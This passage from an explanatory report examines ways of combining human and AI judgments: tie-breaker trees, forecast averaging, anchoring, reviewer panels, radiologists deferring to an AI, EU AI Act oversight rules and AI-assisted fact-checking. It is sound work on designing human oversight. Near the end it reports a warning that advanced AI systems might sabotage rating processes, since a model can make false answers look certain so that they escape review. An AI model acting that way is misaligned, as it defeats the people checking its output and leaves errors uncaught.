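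The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks ties. On average, the tree beat AI advice by 8 points when the first person was among the least accurate and by 1.9 points when they were among the most accurate. But it did worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker was among the least accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people to break ties, since they would see only the disputed cases.

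Disputed cases ranged from 22% of the book reviews to 49% of the hotel reviews, so the tree used between 1.22 and 1.49 human judgments per case, compared with one for AI advice. Some of its advantage may come from this extra labour. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult on difficult cases.

An organisation should also ask whether the tree beats the AI alone. The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and all three make unrelated mistakes. The tree then corrects the AI with probability *p*²(1 − *m*) and spoils a right answer with probability (1 − *p*)²*m*, so it beats the AI if

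*p*²(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)²*m*

People who are right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time. For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is 69%.

### What the tie-breakers let through

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and the person in 13%. The tree's advantage came from how it settled these disagreements:

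| When a person and the AI disagreed | Advised person | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

Tie-breakers were only slightly better than advised people at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. They sided with the AI 18 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 14 points for advised people. They did better mainly because they had no earlier answer of their own to defend and so sided with the AI much more often overall, and the AI was right in 77% of cases.

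However, the tree caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than advised people did. It was right about 10 percentage points more often than they were when the AI was right, but about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. In 100 typical cases, the tree would keep about eight correct AI answers that advised people would have rejected, and accept nearly three more AI mistakes. If accepting a mistake is three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the tree has no advantage.

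When the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, even though they hadn't seen the AI's answer. A blurred image or a convincing fake can mislead both a person and an AI. Collecting human and AI judgments separately stops the AI from influencing people, but human and AI errors can still be correlated.

These figures imply that the tree was, on average, about as accurate as the AI alone. In 100 cases, the AI would be right in 21 of the disagreements and the tie-breakers would settle about 21 correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for advised people. Accuracy varied between datasets, and the tree was more accurate than the AI in some of them. But if the AI is much more accurate than the people available, persuading them to follow its advice more often could work as well as the tree or better. Berger and colleagues found this for the hotel reviews, where the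 AI was right 87% of the time.

### Averaging the two forecasts

When one forecast is 30% and another is 50%, a tie-breaker can't settle the disagreement, and the simplest rule is to average them. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared averaging with letting one side revise its forecast after seeing the other's. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for probabilities on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then showed each model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its own, so the AI was the one taking advice.

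| Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model's revised forecast | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average of model and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved when they were given the human median, but a plain average was more accurate than the revised forecasts. The differences of about 0.01 were statistically significant, although the researchers had not preregistered this comparison and 31 questions is a small sample. The test also does not show that averaging beat the human median.

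In another part of the study, the median forecast of twelve language models had a Brier score of 0.20, about the same as the 0.19 for the tournament's human crowd. Two crowds of similar accuracy are good candidates for averaging if they make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models.

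Averaging two forecasts with unrelated errors beats the better one only if the worse one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. Human forecasts may have been too inaccurate to meet this condition in the venture tournament from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, which used 30 technology projects seeking funding on Kickstarter. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised, while no person's exceeded 0.45. No combination of people and models beat the best model. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, reports that the researchers call this the "augmentation trap".

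However, the researchers identified the best model after they knew how much each project had raised. An organisation has to choose a model beforehand and might pick a worse one. Averaging several forecasts protects it from a bad choice, even if the average is less accurate than the forecast that turns out to be best.

A simple average can also be wrong because it ignores what each forecast is based on. In the earlier dispute with a starting probability of 20%, the AI raised its forecast to 50% because of the newspaper report, while a respondent who knew only about the docker's car would say 33%. Their average is 42%, but the two clues together justify 67%, which is higher than either forecast.

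Some forecasting systems correct for this by making the combined forecast more extreme. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines the probabilities of several AI agents and then pushes the result toward 0% or 100%. In the strike example, that would lower the 42% further. The correction should instead push the forecast away from the 20% that everyone started with. Averaging the two forecasts' log-odds and doubling the distance from the log-odds of 20% gives 67%. But if the respondent and the AI had both read only the newspaper, they would both have said 50%, and the same correction would wrongly have raised this to 80%.

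An organisation could reduce this uncertainty by controlling what each forecaster reads. Xu and colleagues describe research on AI agents in which giving each agent different evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. The port authority could give some documents only to the AI and others only to its respondents. It would then know which evidence the forecasts share, but each forecaster would have less evidence.

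### Using people's revisions without accepting them

Pivoting uses both people's initial estimates and their revisions after seeing the AI's forecast. In the version from *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, experts give an estimate, see the AI's forecast and revise their estimate. The organisation then moves the revised average toward the initial average if the experts relied on the AI too much, or further away from it if they relied on the AI too little.

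Suppose the port authority's respondents initially average 50%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Each person gives the AI the weight that is best for someone working alone, 0.81, so the revised average is

50 − 0.81 × (50 − 30) = 33.8%

If the best weight for the crowd is 0.25, the forecast should be

50 − 0.25 × (50 − 30) = 45%

The port authority should therefore move the revised average 11.2 points back toward the initial average, to 45%. If people had given the AI a weight of only 0.10, their revised average would have been 48%, and the port authority should have moved it 3 points further from the initial average, also to 45%. The result no longer depends on how much each person trusts the AI.

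The right weight, 0.25, is hard to determine. The port authority could estimate it from past questions if it had enough of them. Otherwise it would need a model of how people's information overlaps. If it wrongly assumed that the fifty people's errors were unrelated, it would give the AI a weight of about 0.08 and forecast 48%.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* derives its correction from a simplified model of what the experts and the AI know. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unaided crowd and the crowd that had seen the AI's forecast, and in many cases more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that an organisation can show people an AI's number and still correct their average. But the correction relies on estimates that people gave before seeing the number, which a procedure that shows the number first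 doesn't collect.

### Asking what everyone else will say

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, describe a related method that doesn't need estimates made before people saw the shared information. They ask each person for their own estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. People with private information expect others to stay closer to what everybody knows, so the gap between the average estimate and the average guess shows in which direction the private information points.

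For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. Everyone in a large crowd sees the same 30 flips, which happen to contain only 30% heads. Each person also sees ten flips of their own, and these contain 70% heads on average. As before, the private flips deserve a quarter of the weight, so people average 40%. A typical person now thinks the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and assumes that this is what others saw in their private flips. She therefore expects the others to average

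0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 32.5%

The gap between 40% and 32.5% is 7.5 points. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds the gap once to people's own average, which gives 47.5%. Rilling proposes adding it twice, which gives 55%. Adding it four times would give exactly 70%, but an organisation would have to know how much private information people have before it could choose that multiple. Adding the gap four times would also magnify mistakes, so guesses about others that were 2 points too low would raise the forecast by 8 points.

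Rilling compared seven methods on data from twelve experiments. Adding the gap twice was more accurate than a plain average in all twelve, and it was the most accurate method in eight. When everyone had private flips of a biased coin, it reduced the typical error from 7.5 points to 5.3, about the same as the minimal pivot. The gains were much smaller in the two sets of college basketball forecasts, where the typical difference between probability and outcome fell from 0.436 to 0.423 in one and from 0.434 to 0.431 in the other.

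The minimal pivot is also less reliable for small probabilities. If people average 5% and expect others to average 15%, it gives −5%, which an organisation would have to round up to zero. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the method worked best when the true probability was near 50% and less well when it was near 0% or 100%.

An AI default is also information that everyone shares, so the port authority could try this method by adding a question below the answer box that asks what others will answer on average. Someone who has raised the AI's 30% to 40% because of what she knows might expect others to average 32%, and the gap between those two numbers reflects her private information. But if the woman married to the union official leaves the 30% alone and expects everyone else to do the same, there is no gap. The method can give more weight to private information that people have partly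 used, but it can't recover information they left out of their answers.

### Different starting numbers for different people

An organisation could also keep using starting numbers but vary them. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* proposed anchoring half a crowd to a small value and half to a large one, and tested the idea in four experiments with 1,362 adults. *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas, 2023) describes three experiments using this method.

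In one experiment, 396 people in Argentina answered 30 questions about percentages, such as the share of the country's population under 15. Some saw no anchor, while others first considered either 5% or 95%. In another, 620 people in the United States forecast the following week's COVID-19 cases and deaths after considering numbers about 100 times smaller or larger than recent figures. In both experiments, the anchors made individuals less accurate but the crowd average more accurate, because the spread of answers grew by more than individual error did. The tiny reported p-values come from repeatedly resampling the same answers, so they exaggerate how certain it is that the method would work on new questions.

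The anchors probably helped because those further from the truth had less effect. If the 5% and 95% anchors had influenced people equally, they would have had the same effect on the average as showing everyone 50%. That would have made the average less accurate, because it was already too close to 50% without anchors.

Suppose the right answer is 20% and people would average 30% without an anchor. If the 5% anchor gets a weight of 0.4 and the 95% anchor gets 0.1, the two groups average 20% and 36.5%, and the crowd averages 28%. If both anchors had a weight of 0.4, the crowd would average 38%. The method therefore needs people who already know something about the answer. *Effective utilization of anchor-biased estimates for the wisdom of crowds* also found that an anchor could make estimates more or less accurate, depending on how it compared with the true value.

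Opposed starting numbers can't remove an AI's error if an organisation chooses them by adding to and subtracting from the AI's estimate. But they can show what people would have said without any default. Suppose half the port authority's respondents start from 10% and average 37%, and the other half start from 50% and average 53%. The anchoring index is 16/40, or 0.4. The whole crowd's average is 45%, and the average starting number is 30%. If everyone gives the starting number a weight of 0.4, the average without it would have been

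(45 − 0.4 × 30) / 0.6 = 55%

The port authority could then combine this 55% with the AI's real estimate using whatever weight it thinks best. But people who knew that the AI never produced these starting numbers might ignore them. The port authority could avoid this by using real estimates from two AIs, but those may be too close together. With 25 people in each group, and answers that vary by 15 points within a group, the margin of error on the index is about ±0.2 when the starting numbers are 40 points apart. When they are 10 points apart, it is about ±0.8, which is too large for the correction to be useful. Asking people for their own estimates before showing them anything would be much simpler.

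### Do people judge worse without the AI?

Collecting people's judgments without showing them the AI's number keeps those judgments independent but could make them less accurate. In Schoenegger's earlier trial, individuals forecast better with a capable assistant than with a weak one, and part of that benefit may have come from the assistant's facts and arguments.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a version of this objection in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid people online, who could look up information, to judge whether factual statements were true or false. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. Sometimes people saw this probability, and sometimes they knew only what share of the statements were true. In other arrangements, GPT-4o classified the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

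| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

People who couldn't see the AI's probability were less accurate because they lacked the AI's information, even though they spent longer on each statement and looked things up more often. The effort of people who could see it was 9% to 11% lower. When the AI's answers were used for the statements where its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference well within chance.

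A rule can also correct people's probabilities, which was necessary here because 29% of the statements these participants called definitely false were true. The researchers calculated the best statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and the answers of people who had seen them, and it was right 75.3% of the time. This was hardly better than using the AI's answer when its confidence was high, so collecting everyone's probabilities for a more elaborate rule may not always be worth the effort.

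In the 2026 revision of their paper, the researchers estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Collecting judgments separately can't preserve much human knowledge if people know little that the AI doesn't. That is the case when they fact-check statements from a public database, but some of the port authority's respondents may know things that no AI has read.

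The experiment tested the effect of losing the AI's probability, not of losing an assistant that finds documents or questions a person's reasoning. An organisation could offer such help while hiding the probability, although likely copiers in Ming's pilot seemed to gain nothing from a model that only asked questions. A shared assistant could also make people's errors more correlated by showing everyone the same articles.

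## What this means for human oversight of AI

Shared errors do the most harm when people's job is to catch mistakes. If fifty forecasts all lean slightly the same way, the port authority's average gets slightly worse. But when an organisation has people check an AI's output before acting on it, at least one of them needs to notice when the output is wrong. A second reviewer, however accurate, adds protection only if she can notice faults that her colleague misses.

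### Three reviewers and one fault

Suppose an AI rates the safety of industrial equipment, three people review each rating, and each reviewer misses 20% of the faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose the reviewers see the AI's rating before they inspect the equipment, and in 10% of cases it misleads all three together. If each person still misses 20% of faults overall, each must miss (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 11.1%, of the faults in the other cases. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

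0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ = 10.1%

Nearly thirteen times as many faults get past the panel, even though each reviewer misses faults at the same rate as before. Adding reviewers hardly helps if they share the default. Ten such reviewers would still all miss one fault in ten, compared with about one in ten million if their errors were independent.

The AI could cause the panel to miss more faults even if each reviewer missed fewer. If individual miss rates fell from 20% to 12%, but the AI misled every reviewer about the same 10% of faults, the panel would miss that 10%. A manager who tested the reviewers one at a time would see their improvement but not the panel's decline.

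The 0.8% figure is too low, because some faults are hard for everybody. If 5% of faults would fool any unaided person, and each of three people misses 20% overall, all three will miss the same 5.4%. An AI could make the panel safer if it helped them catch more of these shared misses than it caused. Separate reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5% of sound equipment, and one objection is enough to stop work, three reviewers will stop work on 14% of it.

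### What a falling rejection rate can mean

Organisations rarely see the faults that everyone missed. They can easily count how often reviewers overrule the AI, but that number depends on both how good the AI is and how carefully they check it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital system that introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, before and after eight sites began using the AI between 2019 and 2022. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists rejected the finding in 30% of cases in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

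The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or may have gradually stopped checking them critically. They also suggest that the hospital may have given radiologists reasons to go along with the AI, such as fear of liability for a missed clot.

An invented example shows how learning and deference could both produce the same numbers. Suppose that 12 of every 100 flags are false alarms:

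| | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Second year, if they deferred | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Deferring to a good AI can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching its errors. In the deference row, radiologists are no better at telling good flags from bad ones, and they object to the AI's flags 40% as often. They let eight false alarms through instead of two, but their total mistakes fall from 22 to 16 because they dismiss fewer real clots.

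The hospital's other data don't settle the question. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans before and after the hospital introduced the AI, and death rates stayed roughly the same, but neither figure shows whether the right patients got the diagnosis. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's flag. The radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed a clot in 31% of these cases and that it showed none in 65%. Those percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan.

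Differences between radiologists are also hard to interpret. A typical radiologist in the study read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, so many saw only around seven flags a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags on average would reject none of seven about 41% of the time. The fall in the median radiologist's rejection rate from about 20% to zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists were accepting flags automatically.

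The hospital also cannot identify careful reviewers by how often they look at the AI's evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of alerts, while those who did so for 8% or 45% accepted about 81%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely looked were ignoring the AI, while those who looked most often were finding reasons to reject it.

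### Planted errors and blind readings

An organisation could test whether reviewers are learning or just deferring to the AI by planting errors among its real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers who are learning should reject fewer correct outputs over time but still catch the planted errors. Reviewers who are deferring should also reject fewer correct outputs, but they should catch fewer planted errors as well. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 planted errors in each period.

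Planted errors can also show whether reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Of 100 planted faults, about one should get past all three equipment reviewers if they err independently, and about ten if the default misleads them together.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports a small test of this kind. The researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities for a model of cyberattacks, along with their stated reasons, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but someone who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three 5% of the time. The result would also be more informative with a count of how many of the nine genuine estimates the expert disputed.

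Planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, since a reviewer who spots crude fakes may still miss subtle ones. In a hospital, someone would also have to correct each planted error before it affected a patient's treatment.

Blind re-reading avoids that danger. A second radiologist reads a random sample of the same scans without seeing what the AI or the first radiologist concluded. If blind readers reject 25% of the findings that the AI flagged and assisted readers reject 12%, the AI is changing decisions. The hospital needs other evidence, such as follow-up tests or a panel of specialists, to learn whether those decisions are better. With enough blind readings, the hospital could also test whether radiologists still add information that the AI lacks.

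People who haven't seen the AI's answer are useful for measuring its influence, but they won't necessarily catch more of its errors. In the study by Berger and colleagues, tie-breakers who hadn't seen the AI's answer rejected its mistakes less often than people who had.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

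Awareness is a weak safeguard, as Wilson's team found when they warned students about anchors.

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are some of the most likely uses of the technology, but the rule does not apply to them where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

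None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It postponed the high-risk rules only days before many of them were due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

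The delay happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The amendment also weakened a training duty, so companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Even when the two-person rule applies, it is better at ensuring that two people are present than that they judge independently. Both can start from the match the system proposes. Although the word "separately" suggests that each must do their own check, nothing in the article requires one checker to decide before learning what the other thinks.

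Suppose two people check each face match a system proposes, and each wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm 4% of false matches. If the proposed match misleads both at once in 10% of cases, and each still wrongly confirms 20% overall, both confirm about 11%. Some of these shared errors would occur without automation bias, because a system is most likely to confuse people who look alike, and the resemblance may fool both checkers too. A stricter procedure would show each checker several similar faces without marking the one the system chose.

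It is also hard to verify that oversight works. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests can't easily assess a requirement like Article 14. An inspector can check that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course on automation bias. Finding out whether those staff would reject a wrong output would require something like planting errors for them to catch.

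### Judging AI output with AI help

People also oversee AI by rating what it writes, and developers use those ratings to train and test their models. As models improve, their mistakes become harder for people to spot, so developers have begun to give raters an AI assistant. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

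In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at the same company tested which kinds of help cause this problem. They asked people recruited online to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes among them.

The AI fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of ratings that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the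 89.3% may be slightly too high.

They then gave new groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. People who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided people on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. The verdict alone did no clear harm. The most useful help was a list of search results and quotations without a verdict. It raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on the uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did no detectable harm on the others (64%, compared with 62% without help).

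People who saw the same quotations were often wrong on different sentences, so majority voting improved accuracy. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, individuals who saw the quotations were right 75% of the time on the uncertain sentences, while majority votes were right 85% of the time. Using these votes raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The benefit of assistance did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%, apparently because the raters had more practice. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than no help. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring its reviewers' unaided accuracy, because comparison with an old baseline can make a harmful assistant look useful.

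The arrangement leaves a large gap in oversight because people checked only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure, about 15% of the total. The published accuracies imply that the best version still made about 168 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences no person had checked. Jain and colleagues also warn that more advanced AI systems might sabotage the rating process. If an AI's confidence determines which answers people see, false answers can escape review when the AI seems certain of them. Having people also check a random sample of the confident answers would reduce this risk.

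Another approach is to let two AIs argue. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI, which defended the false statement in half of the cases, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

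The result fits the theory that anchors work through selective recall, since a debate supplies facts on both sides. Still, 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so the low starting accuracy was partly by design.

Jain and colleagues had less success with debate. They showed people one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This didn't lead people to rely too much on the AI, but it didn't make them more accurate either. Their participants could search the web for themselves, and their debate had only one turn, whereas each side in the October study had three.

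The October study also compared ways of combining several people's judgments. Votes by small groups were right 43% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards, or 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. People in discussion groups were right 63% of the time after reading the debate and 62% after the discussion, so the discussion did not improve their accuracy. The voting figures come from a reanalysis of the same participants and seem to cover 72 groups, so weighting the votes by confidence changed only about two group decisions.

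Replacing the people with copies of one AI made conformity a bigger problem. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them deliberate in panels of three. Copies that were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Among the outnumbered copies, those given the true belief abandoned a correct answer more often than those given the false belief switched to one. Panels of seven copies were no more accurate than panels of three. But deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that combined different models with different assigned backgrounds. An organisation that uses AI reviewers may therefore gain more from using different models than from adding copies of the same one.

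### Risk panels and model-generated figures

Some researchers already use AI-generated probabilities to estimate the risks of AI. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the phrase means.

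The usual method is to ask a panel of experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered risks in areas they knew and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Such panels are hard to recruit. Of 826 experts the researchers invited through two of their channels, 163 completed the survey. Language models can produce estimates with far less effort, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several projects that have used them this way, including one that looked for risks in nuclear reactors.

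*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used estimates from human experts and from language models to study nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers. They gave their own estimates, discussed them and then revised them. This is an own-first procedure, except that the experts considered other people's views instead of an AI's. Language models playing the role of experts produced separate estimates.

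The models' probabilities were close to the experts'. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the models often predicted a smaller increase than the experts did, and with less uncertainty. They also predicted less total harm, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The researchers could learn this only because the experts and the models made their estimates independently. If the experts had started from the models' figures, their own estimates might have ended up closer to those figures, and the disagreement would have been harder to see.

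The researchers relied on the models' estimates to cover all nine kinds of attack and had one expert review those estimates for implausible values. This is close to a default-first procedure. The review should catch an estimate that is a hundred times too high, but a moderate error can look plausible and pass. Such errors also compound, because total harm is the product of the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. If all four figures were 30% too low, the total would be 76% too low (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

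No published panel on AI risk appears to have tested how much a model's estimates sway its experts by showing them to a random half of the panel. The effect could be large, because the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys on human extinction showed that people's estimates of very small probabilities are easy to shift. A model's estimates may also be least reliable when they concern how dangerous the model itself is. If its estimate of what it can help an attacker do is too low, every expert who starts from that estimate may make the same mistake.
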